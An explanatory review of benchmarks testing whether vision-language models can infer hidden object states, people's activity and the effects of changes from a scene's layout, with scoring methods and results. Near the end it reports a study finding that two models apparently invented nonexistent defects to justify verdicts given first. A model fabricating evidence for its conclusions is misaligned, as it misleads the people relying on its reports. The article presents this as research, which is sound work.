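# Can vision-language models infer hidden object states, human activity and the effects of changes from the layout of a scene?

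## What does it mean to infer something from a layout rather than see it?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models behind the best-known chat assistants are VLMs. Researchers have tested VLMs heavily on spatial layout, meaning where objects are in a scene, which way they face, and what supports, contains or hides what. Most of these tests concern facts that a careful viewer could point to in the picture. A newer and smaller group concerns facts that the layout implies but does not show: what state an object is in, what people did or are trying to do in a place, and what would happen if something there moved.

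### What a model receives and what its score means

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design of a VLM in *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a projection module converts them into the form a language model uses for words. The language model takes these vectors and the question and writes an answer piece by piece. It estimates P(A | I, Q), the probability of an answer A given an image I and a question Q. This basic design includes no map of the room. Some designers add depth measurements or a second encoder for 3D shape. Without these, the model has to work out depth and hidden surfaces from a flat picture. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) write in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that most VLMs struggle to do this from a single image, and they list occlusion, where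 one object blocks the view of another, among the difficulties.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Researchers call the answers in the key the ground truth, whether they came from a laser scan, a simulator or a human annotator. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the share of right answers, and it means little without the chance level and the human baseline. The chance level is the score to expect from random guessing, for example 25% with four options. *MindEdit-Bench* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offered between 8 and 24 options, which lowered the chance level to between 4% and 13%. The human baseline is the score of people who answer the same questions from the same input.

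The video questions of Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialBench*, show how to read a score against both. Random guessing scored 25.3, people 96.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.8 and GPT-4o-mini 30.9. GPT-4o-mini's figure looks like almost a third of the job done, yet it is less than six points above guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had covered roughly 70% of the distance from guessing to people. (Only roughly, because some of the questions want a number, and for those there is no random-guess score.)

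Human baselines also depend on how people's answers are combined. MindEdit-Bench took the majority vote of three annotators on every question, which gave 81% to 97% depending on the task. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) averaged the individual scores of 30 adults, who got 68.8% when they counted the cubes in a partly hidden tower. A majority vote cancels out individual mistakes that would lower an average, so a 30-point gap between a model and people does not mean the same thing in both studies.

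### One desk, four questions

Suppose a photograph shows a desk with its chair pushed back. A closed laptop is on the desk, with a half-full mug to its right. A cable leaves the laptop, loops round the front of the mug and drops out of sight behind the desk.

| Kind of question | Example | Evidence in the photograph | Background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Is the mug or the chair nearer to the laptop? | The positions of all three | Rough sizes of mugs and chairs, to judge scale |
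| Hidden state | Is the laptop charging? | A cable enters the laptop, but its far end is out of view | Laptop cables usually carry power, though some lead to a monitor |
| Activity | Has the person who was working here left for the day? | The chair, the drink, the closed lid, the laptop still on its cable | People push a chair back to stand up, and tend to finish a drink and pack up before going home |
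| Counterfactual | If someone slid the laptop to the left end of the desk, would the mug move? | The cable's path round the mug and its visible slack | A cable that snags at one end tightens when the other end moves, and pushes whatever it touches |

The answer to an observational question describes only what the input shows. It can still be hard to work out, because the viewer has to judge distance in the photograph. A little background knowledge helps, since the known size of a mug gives a scale for everything near it. The other three questions are inferential, because two people could agree on the position of every visible object and still disagree about whether the laptop is charging.

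*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, December 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, the best-known test of observable layout. It has over 5,000 questions on 288 videos of real indoor spaces. Its eight tasks include counting objects, estimating the size of a room, saying which object is nearest to another, and giving the order in which objects first appeared. A numerical answer earns a tenth of a point for each of ten error tolerances it meets, from 50% down to 5%, so an estimate of 88 cm for a desk 100 cm wide earns 0.8. On a subset of 400 questions, people averaged 79%, 33 points ahead of the best model of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and scored between 94% and 100% on the tasks about arrangement and order of appearance. Seven of the twelve open-source models scored below the chance baseline.

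Those numbers are now out of date. In September 2026, *SpatialSpeak* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 73.0 on VSI-Bench for a small model trained for spatial questions. By then, *ReVSI* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had found many errors in the benchmark's answer key, and had also found that a program that always answered "2" would score 62% on the counting task. Such a fixed answer is a shortcut, meaning a cue that yields the right answer without the reasoning under test. Another revision, VSI-Bench-Debiased, drops the questions that a text-only model can answer (*SpatialDuet*, 2026). *ReVSI*'s rebuilt benchmark leaves out the order-of-appearance task. On it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.9, against an average of 57.2 on the same seven tasks in the original, and *SpatialSpeak* reported 62.8 for its method. Models have therefore made real progress on visible layout since 2024, though less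 than the headline scores suggest.

A perfect score on VSI-Bench would not be enough for a home robot to tidy the desk. Liu and colleagues write that robots need spatial reasoning for tasks such as grasping objects, avoiding obstacles and moving through clutter, and measurement helps with all of these to some extent. But the robot must also judge whether the drink's owner is coming back before it pours the drink away, and whether someone left the laptop to charge before it unplugs it. Before it lifts the laptop, it should predict how the cable will affect the mug. A software assistant that answers questions through a phone camera, such as whether a charger is still on, faces the first two problems even though it can't move objects.

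### Reasoning back to an explanation

A hidden state, also called a "latent state" in papers, is a fact about an object or place that the input does not show directly but gives evidence for. For example, the towers in StateSight are stacks of cubes that Lin drew from an angle. The task is to count all the cubes, including the hidden ones that support visible cubes. The answer follows strictly because every raised cube in the drawings rests on a full column. The evidence is weaker for the charging laptop. The cable makes charging likely, but if the socket behind the desk were switched off, the laptop would not be charging and the image would look the same.

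Activity inference is concluding what people did, are doing or intend to do from the arrangement of a scene or from their positions in it. A related term is affordance, a use that an object or place makes possible for someone. A chair affords sitting even if no one has ever sat in it, so a model can identify an affordance correctly without inferring what happened in the room.

Both the laptop question and the question about its owner call for abductive inference, which is reasoning from evidence to the explanation that best accounts for it. The reasoner considers several explanations and compares what each would lead one to expect with the scene. If the owner had gone home, that would fit the closed lid but not the abandoned drink, and many people would have taken the laptop with them. If a cleaner had moved the chair, that would explain only the chair. A short break explains the chair, the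 drink, the lid and the cable, so it is the best of the three explanations. It is still not proven, because a layer of dust on the drink would rule it out, and a model that reasons well should then change its answer.

### Four near relatives

Several other abilities sit close to these inferences, and benchmarks often mix them.

Object relations, such as "the mug is to the right of the laptop" or "the cable goes round the mug", are the premises of an inference from layout. Benchmark builders often store them in a scene graph, a list of the objects in a scene with their positions and relations that a program can query. A model can get every entry in the graph right and still draw the wrong conclusion.

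Motion tracking means following an object from frame to frame. A video can show someone standing up and rolling a chair back, but a photograph taken afterwards shows only the result. For this reason, every question in *CausalSpatial* (2026) comes with one still image and a written description of a movement. This separates predicting an effect from tracking motion.

A change of viewpoint moves the observer but not the scene. In one task of MindEdit-Bench, the model has to imagine standing at object A and facing object B, and then say where C is. The visible positions fully determine the answer, even though no photograph shows the room from there, so Yu and colleagues separate such questions from those in which an object moves. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) groups problems more broadly, using "imagination" for the many spatial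 problems that are hard because the input does not directly show the information they need. The narrower division is more useful for diagnosis, because a model may rotate a scene correctly but fail to infer who left it that way.

General visual common sense is the hardest to separate from inference based on layout. A mug probably holds coffee or tea, and that would be the best guess wherever the mug stood. One test is to imagine the objects rearranged: if the answer would stay the same, it doesn't depend on the layout. The best guess about the owner, by contrast, would change if the chair were tucked in and the mug washed.

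### Hypothetical changes and true counterfactuals

VLM researchers mostly use "counterfactual question" to mean a question about how a scene would be if someone made a stated change to it. The model is given the current scene and a description of the change, and it predicts the result. CausalSpatial and MindEdit-Bench both work this way, as does *FlowBench* (2026), which takes some of its scenes from videos of robots handling objects.

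Philosophers and statisticians usually mean something stronger. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if I do this) and counterfactuals (what would have happened had things been different). *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) applies the ladder to images, placing questions about a specific change to the scene on the second rung and questions about a different past condition on the third. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* gives the example of a judge considering whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's action, which is a third-rung question. In symbols, such a question concerns P(Y<sub>x</sub> | X = x′, Y = y), the probability of an outcome under condition x, given that the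 condition was in fact x′ and the outcome was y.

The difference is whether the reasoner must first work out hidden facts. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) breaks a true counterfactual into three steps: infer the hidden facts of the original event from its outcome (abduction), change one condition (intervention), and compute the new result (prediction). One of the short programs it uses to show this takes an input x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is more than 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose the program returned −4 for x = 10, and the question is what it would have returned for x = 20. The reasoner has to infer that r was 6, keep it at 6, and compute 6 × 20 = 120. Anyone who already knows r can skip the first step, and the question drops to the second rung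 (intervention). Models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 25% to 40% in accuracy when they had to do the first step themselves. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many earlier "counterfactual" tests of language models left this step out and so overestimated the models.

People also treat the two kinds of question differently. In *What would have happened?*, Gerstenberg (2022) showed participants clips of two balls and a gate, with a block in front of the gate that sometimes moved. Judgments made in advance about whether ball B would go through the gate without ball A differed from judgments made afterwards about whether it would have gone through, because people judging in advance had to guess what the block would do. In a second experiment, only the judgments about what would have happened matched what people said about whether A had caused B to go through.

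The question "Would the mug on the desk move if someone slid the laptop to the left?" belongs to the second rung. A third-rung question would start from an event, such as "The mug tipped over this morning when the owner stood up. Would it have tipped if the cable had not been there?" Answering it requires first working out whether the cable or an elbow caught the mug. The laptop question is easier, but it also depends on hidden facts. How far the laptop can slide before the cable tightens depends on how much slack lies behind the desk, where the camera cannot see.

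## How can a benchmark know the right answer when the picture does not show it?

Someone in the room could lean over the desk to see how much slack a cable has, but a photograph may not show it, so the benchmark's builders need another source for the answer. They have four main options: the stored state of the program that rendered the scene, part of a recording withheld from the model, geometry computed from a 3D reconstruction, and agreement among people. All four can introduce errors into the answer key.

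### The stored state of a generator

A program that draws scenes starts from a full description of each one, so the benchmark's builder can get the answer from that description. StateSight, which Lin published in August 2026, works this way. Its program samples a state z at random, a renderer R turns z into the image R(z), and a function F computes the label F(z) from the same z. Nobody has to interpret the image to label it, which rules out annotators' mistakes.

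For a cube tower, z is a height map, a grid of whole numbers giving the height of the stack on each square of the floor. R draws the stacks from an angle and F adds up the numbers. If four squares hold 3, 2, 1 and 1 cubes, the label is 7, even if the drawing hides some of them. In the second task, the model sees six lettered squares that would fold into a cube and has to name the letter that would be opposite a highlighted one. In the third, it has to count the separate gray regions in a 10-by-10 grid, where cells connect only along their edges. The whole grid is visible, so this task tests careful looking more than inference.

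| Task | 30 adults | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube nets | 80.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Cube towers | 68.8% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| Connected grids | 64.3% | 28.3% | 7.3% |

The models answered 300 items per task, and the people answered 20. People could zoom in but not sketch. Lin switched off both models' reasoning, so the scores measure how well they answer immediately, and they might do better with reasoning on. Lin also asked the models for written derivations on 30 items per task. This did not reliably help, and only 64 of the 180 derivations reached the right answer. Lin classified 72 of the failures as misreadings of the image and 41 as wrong procedures.

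A correct label can be impossible to work out from the image. The rule that every raised cube rests on a full column determines the height of any column whose top is visible. But a short column completely hidden behind a taller one would count towards the total without appearing in the drawing. Lin reports no check for such columns, and if there are any, they would lower the scores of both people and models.

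Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) built *Spatial-IQ* so that every hidden object can be inferred from what is visible. They stacked boxes, cans and cubes in a physics simulator, and kept an object only if the camera could see it or if it had to be there to hold up another object they had kept. People who typed in the total number of objects got 82.1% right. The best model in this July 2026 study, Qwen3.5-27B, got 17.7%.

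Both benchmarks are much simpler than a furnished room. In a tower of cubes, only another cube can hold a cube up, whereas a shelf in a real room may hang from hidden brackets. The cubes also have no uses, so a model can deduce the answer from a fixed rule without knowing what objects are for. A simulator could store whether a laptop is charging, but its designer would first have to decide how often a plugged-in laptop is not charging, and a model's score would depend partly on whether its estimate matched the designer's guess.

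### The part of the recording that the model does not see

If a camera had filmed the desk all day, the benchmark's builder could show the model the scene at noon and check the afternoon's footage to see whether the owner came back. *Black Swan* (2024) does this with 1,655 short videos of mishaps, each cut into a beginning, a middle with the surprising event, and an end. An annotator watched the beginning and wrote three guesses about what would happen next. The annotator then watched the end and replaced any guesses it ruled out with new explanations. Finally, the annotator watched the middle and judged the explanations again. In the central task, a model sees the beginning and the end and picks one of three accounts of the middle.

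Each video had a single annotator, and some annotators made mistakes. Poor picture quality led one to reject the correct claim that a car had hit the sidewalk. A deeper problem is that a recording shows only one of the things that could have happened. *DiffAnt* (2023), a method for predicting people's next actions in video, can make several sensible predictions for a scene, of which only one matches the footage. The owner of the laptop might have meant to be back in five minutes and then had a phone call that lasted until evening. Inferring a short break would be reasonable, but an answer key based on the footage would mark it wrong.

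*Black Swan* partly avoids this problem because the correct option in its multiple-choice questions is an explanation that fits the beginning and end of the video, even if it isn't what happened. For some videos, the middle later ruled out every explanation the annotator had offered, so the option marked correct is a reasonable guess that turned out to be false. In late 2024, GPT-4o scored 57.0% on the questions about those videos and 67.1% on the others. These questions test abductive inference fairly, since the model has the same evidence the annotator had, but the score measures agreement with one person's reasonable guess.

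### Geometry from a 3D reconstruction

For real rooms, benchmark builders often compute the answer from measurements. A depth scanner, or software working from ordinary photographs, estimates how far each visible surface is from the camera. Software then combines the measurements from different views into a 3D model of the room, and people or a program mark where each object is. A program can then calculate the answer from the model. For example, it can check whether a lamp is visible from the door by tracing straight lines between them and testing whether another surface gets in the way.

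Errors can enter at every step. According to *ReVSI*, reconstructions miss objects that are clearly visible in the video and get the identities or sizes of others wrong. Even a perfect reconstruction of the room can give an unfair answer key, because many VLMs receive only 16 to 64 frames of a video and the object in question may appear in none of them. *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which has 3,862 questions about scanned indoor scenes, warns that flaws in the reconstructed surfaces can change whether one object seems to touch, support or block another. This matters for hidden states because an error of a centimetre could decide whether the cable seems to touch the mug, even though it hardly affects the distance from the mug to the wall.

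The formula can also be wrong. Sun, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026), in *ReSTI*, audited STI-Bench, a benchmark of 2,064 questions about positions and movements in video. Some of its questions ask where an object is relative to the camera. The scans behind them store object positions in one coordinate system and camera positions in another, so the computation needs two conversions:

c<sub>cam</sub> = P<sup>−1</sup> A<sup>−1</sup> c<sub>ann</sub>

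Here c<sub>ann</sub> is the object's position in the annotators' coordinates, A<sup>−1</sup> converts it to the coordinates of the raw scan, and P<sup>−1</sup> converts that to a position as seen from the camera. The released answers were consistent with a computation that left out A<sup>−1</sup>. One label placed a white table 9.15 metres from where it stood. Across the benchmark, Sun and colleagues kept the original value for 652 questions, corrected it for 547, and worked out a new one for 583 whose wording or conventions had not specified what to measure. They dropped the other 282.

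Human checking before release catches many of these errors. Yu and colleagues report that when annotators checked 1,172 software-generated questions for MindEdit-Bench, 64.7% were correct as written, 20.9% had a wrong answer in the key, and 14.4% did not make clear which object they referred to. An unchecked benchmark with error rates like these can't support conclusions about small differences between models.

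Geometry also covers only part of what a layout implies. It can show that a cupboard door would hit a chair if opened, but not whether the laptop is drawing power or why the chair stands where it does.

### Agreement among people

The remaining option is to ask people, which is often the only option for activity inference. The usual procedure is to show several annotators the same picture and store the majority answer. This works well when nearly everyone agrees.

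*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) examined how people disagree about what a photograph shows. Five people judged whether a photograph made a statement true, made it false or left it open. They were unanimous on 92 of the 225 items and split four to one on 68. The remaining 65 were more divided, and on eight of those no answer had a majority. Disagreement was probably higher than in an ordinary benchmark, because the study used only statements that an older dataset had marked as undecided by a caption of the same photograph. Overall, the photographs did not produce more agreement than the captions. Disagreement was lower with the photograph on 63 items and higher on 85.

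The annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed, which suggests they were not just guessing. Their confidence averaged 5.41 on a scale from 1 to 6 when all five agreed, and 4.76 when they split three to two. A three-to-two split can therefore mean that two people saw a good reason for the minority answer, and a majority vote discards that reason.

People can disagree even about what is visible in a picture. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) audited POPE, a popular test that asks whether an object is in a picture, and estimated that nearly one in ten of its questions has a wrong or ambiguous label. One ambiguous case is a dining table under plates.

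Disagreement among models may be an unreliable sign that a question is ambiguous, although having several models vote would be cheaper. In one comparison in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), eight models agreed on 83.5% of the images, including some on which people were deeply divided.

### When several answers remain reasonable

In StateSight's notation, a picture settles a question if the label F(z) is the same for every state z that could have produced the picture. A picture of a tower with all its column tops in view meets this condition. The photograph of the desk does not, because it would look the same with the wall socket on or off. More evidence may change that. A charging light on the laptop, for example, would settle the question or come close.

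When the evidence doesn't settle a question, the best answer is a probability, and an answer key with one "correct" option can't score it properly. Suppose the laptop is charging in 70% of scenes that look like this one. One model always gives "charging" a probability of 100%, and another gives it 70%. If each has to pick one option, both pick "charging" and score 70%. No model could do better from the picture alone, so the 30% error rate doesn't measure the quality of their reasoning.

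The Brier score separates the two models. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability a model gives to an answer and y is 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The certain model has an error of 0 in 70% of the scenes and 1 in the other 30%:

0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30

The second model is a little off every time, but never badly:

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

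If the true share is q, always stating q gives an expected score of q(1 − q), as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, and any other fixed probability gives a worse one. Statisticians call such a measure a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests whether language models state appropriate confidence, uses the Brier score because a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

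This only works if the answer key records the true state of each scene. If annotators voted on each photograph instead, most would presumably choose "charging" every time, and the key would be wrong for the 30% of scenes where that is false.

| Probability the model gives to "charging" | Expected Brier score, true states in the key | Brier score, majority votes in the key |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
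| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ranking of the first two models flips. Scoring a benchmark against majority votes would favor the overconfident model, and training on those votes would make a model more overconfident.

One remedy is to keep all the annotators' answers and compare the model's probabilities with their distribution. A common measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If people split three to two and a model is certain of the majority's answer, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.4. Riedler and colleagues compared 13 VLMs with their annotators in this way and found that the models matched people less well on photographs than on captions. However, this measures agreement with human opinion, and people may be wrong about how often laptops with a cable are charging.

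When the builder does have true states, probabilities can also show how well a model uses new evidence. *RevealBelief* (2026) presents a method for answering spatial questions about scanned rooms from partial views. One more view lowered the method's Brier score from 0.1895 to 0.1475 for objects hidden from the first view, and from 0.1248 to 0.0691 for visible objects. The method was thus less reliable about hidden objects both before and after the extra view, as one would expect if the second view often left them partly out of sight.

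### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most benchmarks still report plain accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and their scores are hard to compare because the number of options differs. The standard correction assumes that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

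*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) puts several spatial benchmarks on one scale by correcting scores for chance, so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect.

In July 2026, the best of 15 models scored 36.9% on a MindEdit-Bench task about moving objects. The questions have 14 to 16 options, so guessing would score about 1/15, or 6.7%. Corrected for guessing, the model's score is (0.369 − 0.067) / (1 − 0.067), or about 0.32. On a four-option test, the same corrected score would correspond to a raw score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.32, or about 49%, so 36.9% on this task is a better result than 45% on a four-option test. It is still poor compared with people's 80.8% on the task, which corrects to 0.79.

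The assumption that models guess evenly among the options often fails. Rim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same counting task with three, four and five options. The corrected scores would have been about equal if the correction had fully accounted for the number of options, but they were 23.7%, 17.8% and 0.0%. Most of the wrong options in the benchmark were built to match particular mistakes, such as merging two columns into one, so a model that makes such a mistake picks the matching option rather than guessing. Corrected scores can even be negative: on a three-option question about hidden blocks, Qwen3.5-27B got −20.9%, clearly worse than random guessing. The correction also doesn't account for wrong options that a model can rule out without the picture, which text-only controls are meant to detect.

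### Options or free answers

Multiple choice makes grading easy and repeatable, but the options show the model what kinds of answer to consider. This is a drawback because thinking of the right explanation is a large part of abductive inference. Someone who had not thought of a cleaner moving the chair might still recognise that explanation as the best of three options.

*OVO-S-Bench* (2026) compared the two answer formats on 200 spatial questions. GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% in multiple choice and 45.0% when it had to write its own answer. Multiple choice also hid partial knowledge, since 37% of the model's written answers to the questions it got wrong in that format were at least partly right. *Spatial-IQ* found the opposite effect for Claude Opus 4.6, which typed the correct total 14.1% of the time but did no better than chance when given five options. People scored about the same in both formats,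 with 82.1% when typing and 82.7% in multiple choice after correction. So neither format is always easier for models, and much depends on how tempting the wrong options are.

Free-form answers need a grader. People can recognise a good explanation that the benchmark's builders never thought of, but they are slow and expensive. *Black Swan* paid $0.45 for each judgment, which took four to five minutes, and limited the number of videos and graders to save money. Human graders may also favour fluent, detailed writing, which could explain why they gave GPT-4o's predictions of what would happen next 3.72 out of 5 for correctness and people's predictions 3.38.

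A language model can grade thousands of answers quickly, and it does so more accurately when it has a reference answer to compare them with. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a program could check the free answers exactly. It measured agreement with that program on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple-choice scores reached only 0.26, mostly because the model being tested picked the right option for problems it could not solve without the options. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged the free answers without a reference, and 0.98 with one. A far smaller model with a reference reached 0.97.

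Model graders also do well when a question about an image has one definite answer. In *VISTAQA* (2026), agreement between GPT-5.4's verdicts and human graders' was 0.86 on a similar scale, while a program that checked for identical wording agreed with the human graders no better than chance.

Questions with several reasonable answers are harder to grade this way. In the *Black Swan* task about the missing middle, a small language model compared each explanation with the annotators' explanations and rated the match from 1 to 5. People's explanations averaged 1.92 and GPT-4o's averaged 2.08. Human graders, who judged whether each explanation made sense for the video, gave people 4.11 for correctness and GPT-4o 3.41. The automatic grader marked down good explanations because they differed from the stored ones. A stronger grader might have done better, but it would have the same problem with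 only a few references. Chandak and colleagues suggest storing a list of correct answers for each question. For the desk, that list could include a short break and a phone call in the next room, but not going home for the day.

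## Can models tell what state an object is in and what it is connected to?

A model can use a charging light to tell whether the laptop on the desk is charging, but only if it can distinguish a lit light from a dark one. Conclusions about hidden states depend on visible ones, such as whether a switch is up, a door is ajar or a plug is in its socket. If a model misreads a visible state, even sound reasoning will carry the error into its conclusion.

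### States in plain view

In 2024, models were much better at identifying an object than its state. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 25,735 frames from videos of people slicing apples, melting chocolate and so on, with ten descriptions to choose from for each frame. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions but doesn't write text, chose a description with the right object for 92% of the frames and the right state for only 61%. Three similar models showed the same drop of about 30 points. When the wrong options included close alternatives, such as "an apple that is cut" for a whole apple, CLIP's accuracy on states fell to 41%.

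The same problem appeared in models that write text. Newman and colleagues tested three of them on a subset of the frames, and the best, a version of LLaVA-NeXT, scored 77% with the ordinary options and 66% with the close alternatives. Cropping the picture to the object made little difference for most of the caption-matching models, so a cluttered background was probably not the main cause.

A score of this kind still gives credit for lucky guesses, and for an answer that the model would have given to any picture. Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, published in October 2025, made both much harder to get away with. They picked 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos, each showing one object in two states, such as a door slightly open and then fully open. Each pair comes with three tasks:

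- **State identification.** The model sees one image and chooses between the two descriptions. It then does the same for the other image.
- **Image retrieval.** The model reads one description and chooses between the two images. It then does the same for the other description.
- **Change identification.** The model sees both images and picks what happened between them, such as "open the door", from four options.

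A pair counts as passed only if all five answers are right. Random guessing would pass 1.56% of pairs (0.5⁴ × 0.25).

| Model | Average accuracy, tasks scored separately | Pairs with all five answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 1.56% |
| NVILA-8B | 53.8% | 0.25% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 57.8% | 1.98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.6% | 5.45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.8% | 6.19% |
| GPT-4o | 65.7% | 10.89% |

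Five of the six open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) scored within 1.5 points of chance, four of them below it. NVILA chose the right image for 50.25% of the descriptions, about what guessing would give, but it got both descriptions in a pair right only 0.74% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It gave the same letter almost every time, regardless of the description. According to Ukai and colleagues, 93% of the errors in the two-option tasks were of this kind.

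Even GPT-4o's 10.89% is due in large part to luck. It passed state identification on 32.7% of the pairs, image retrieval on 50.5% and change identification on 45.0%. If its results on the three tasks had been independent, it would have passed all three on 7.4% of the pairs (0.327 × 0.505 × 0.450). A model that recognized the states in some pairs and guessed at the rest would tend to pass all three tasks on the same pairs. With these scores, it could have passed all three on as many as 32.7%, but GPT-4o's result is much closer to 7.4%.

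Ukai and colleagues found that some of the missing information was already in the model. For each pair, they compared how strongly the model leaned towards answering "A" for each image, and assigned "A" to the image with the stronger leaning. This got 73.8% of the pairs right. That score slightly overstates the model's ability, because the method always gives the two images different letters, so guessing would score 50% rather than 25%. Corrected for guessing, the result is about 0.48, which suggests that the model could distinguish the two states in about half of the pairs. The method also needs a second image for comparison, which a robot looking at one cupboard door wouldn't have.

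GPT-4o's results also depended on the kind of state. It passed 17.4% of the pairs that differed in position or orientation, such as open and closed, but only 5.6% of those that differed in function, such as on and off. The charging light is an example of a functional difference. GPT-4o passed 3.2% of the pairs where the visible difference was slight.

*Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026) later used the same image pairs and found that models trained only on first-person video rely on what the hands are doing and make too little use of the object. For example, such a model could infer that a door is opening from a hand pulling the handle, without using the appearance of the door itself. This shortcut is not available in a room with no people in it.

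### The same room before and after

In *M³-Verse*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether models notice changes of state across a whole room. They used a household simulator to open books, switch off lamps, empty cups and move things around in 270 scenes, and filmed each scene before and after. People also made such changes by hand in 29 real scenes. The model receives both videos and a question, such as whether a particular lamp was on or off in each.

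People scored 89.8% on the simulated scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.6% on the benchmark and GPT-5 scored 45.1%, compared with 24.1% for guessing. Qwen3-14B, a language model that saw no video, reached 34.4% from the wording of the questions and options, so some of the other models' lead over guessing probably comes from the wording too. The overall score also covers questions such as how far an object moved and which room the camera visited first. The category closest to object states compares attributes across the two videos, including color as well as states like open and on. In that category, people scored 92.3% and GPT-5 scored 46.5%.

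The gap between models and people is real, but the way Wei and colleagues built the benchmark widened it. They discarded simulated questions that a small model answered correctly every time, and for the real scenes they kept the questions that models often failed. They also ran Gemini and GPT-5 with very little reasoning. In about a fifth of the questions, they replaced the right answer with "No correct option is listed", and models scored 12 points lower on average on these than on the ordinary questions. A model that scores 45% here might do considerably better on an ordinary selection of changes.

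To find out where the models went wrong, Wei and colleagues had some of them describe short clips of each video, merge the descriptions into one summary per video, and then answer from the two summaries alone. InternVL3.5-8B's score rose from 31.0% to 38.5%, with nearly all of the gain on questions that compare the two videos. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model had detected the changes but lost track of them amid a lot of irrelevant visual detail.

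That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair. InternVL3.5 was given 60 frames of each video when it answered directly and 50 frames of every short clip when it wrote descriptions, so its gain may come from having more views of the room. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was given 200 frames of each video in the direct test, gained less, from 35.9% to 38.5%.

### Judging physical work

All of these models are old by the standards of December 2026. *REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives more current results for 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. It tests them on 1,378 computer-rendered photographs of the kind that solar installers and car repairers take to document their work. For each photograph, a model has to decide whether it meets a written requirement and report a fact about the scene. The answer key for these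 facts comes from the program that rendered the scene.

Models read text very well. The average score was between 90% and 100% on eight of the ten items that asked for text or digits. Models were far less reliable about small parts and how things relate to each other.

| What the model had to report | Average of 26 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the bolt that holds the bracket to the roof present? | 67% | 82% |
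| Does any wire touch the roof? | 57% | 74% |
| Is the tape measure leaning? | 55% | 82% |
| What does the tape measure read, to within 1/8 inch? | 11% | 36% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the three yes/no questions. Models that read text well were not clearly better at these judgments, so progress in reading labels and number plates is weak evidence that a model can see whether a cable is touching a mug.

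Models often misjudge whether a tape measure is tilted. To measure the gap under a solar panel, an installer stands the tape on the roof at right angles to it. In the photographs that met this requirement, the tape was always within 5° of upright, but the models called it tilted 75% of the time. They made this mistake more often when the photographer had rotated the camera. Perrault and colleagues conclude that the models judged the tape against the edges of the picture instead of against the panel. This is a failure to use the spatial layout, because seeing whether a tape is square to a roof takes no special knowledge of solar panels. The camera's position can also matter for household devices, and one test in *VISTA* (2026) has models read settings such as an air fryer's timer knob from different viewpoints.

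Misreadings like these explain most of the wrong rejections that Perrault and colleagues could trace. In three of the eleven kinds of scene, the requirement and the factual question concern the same thing. If a model rejects a good photograph in these scenes, its answer to the factual question shows whether it misread the scene or misapplied the requirement. The models applied the requirement consistently, rejecting at least 89% of the photographs in which they reported a defect, but many of the defects did not exist. The models reported a nonexistent defect in 97% of the wrong rejections for the tape measure, 74% for an angle gauge that should sit on the panel, and 63% for the roof brackets.

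A model might also reject a photograph for some other reason and then invent a defect to justify the rejection, because the prompt asked for the verdict first. Perrault and colleagues checked this by showing 150 photographs to nine of the models again and asking for the verdict last or not at all. Seven models reported defects about as often as before. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported only half as many when it didn't have to give a verdict, and Gemma 4 31B also reported fewer, so those two probably invented some defects to justify their verdicts. Nobody has traced the opposite error, where a model accepts a photograph it should reject.

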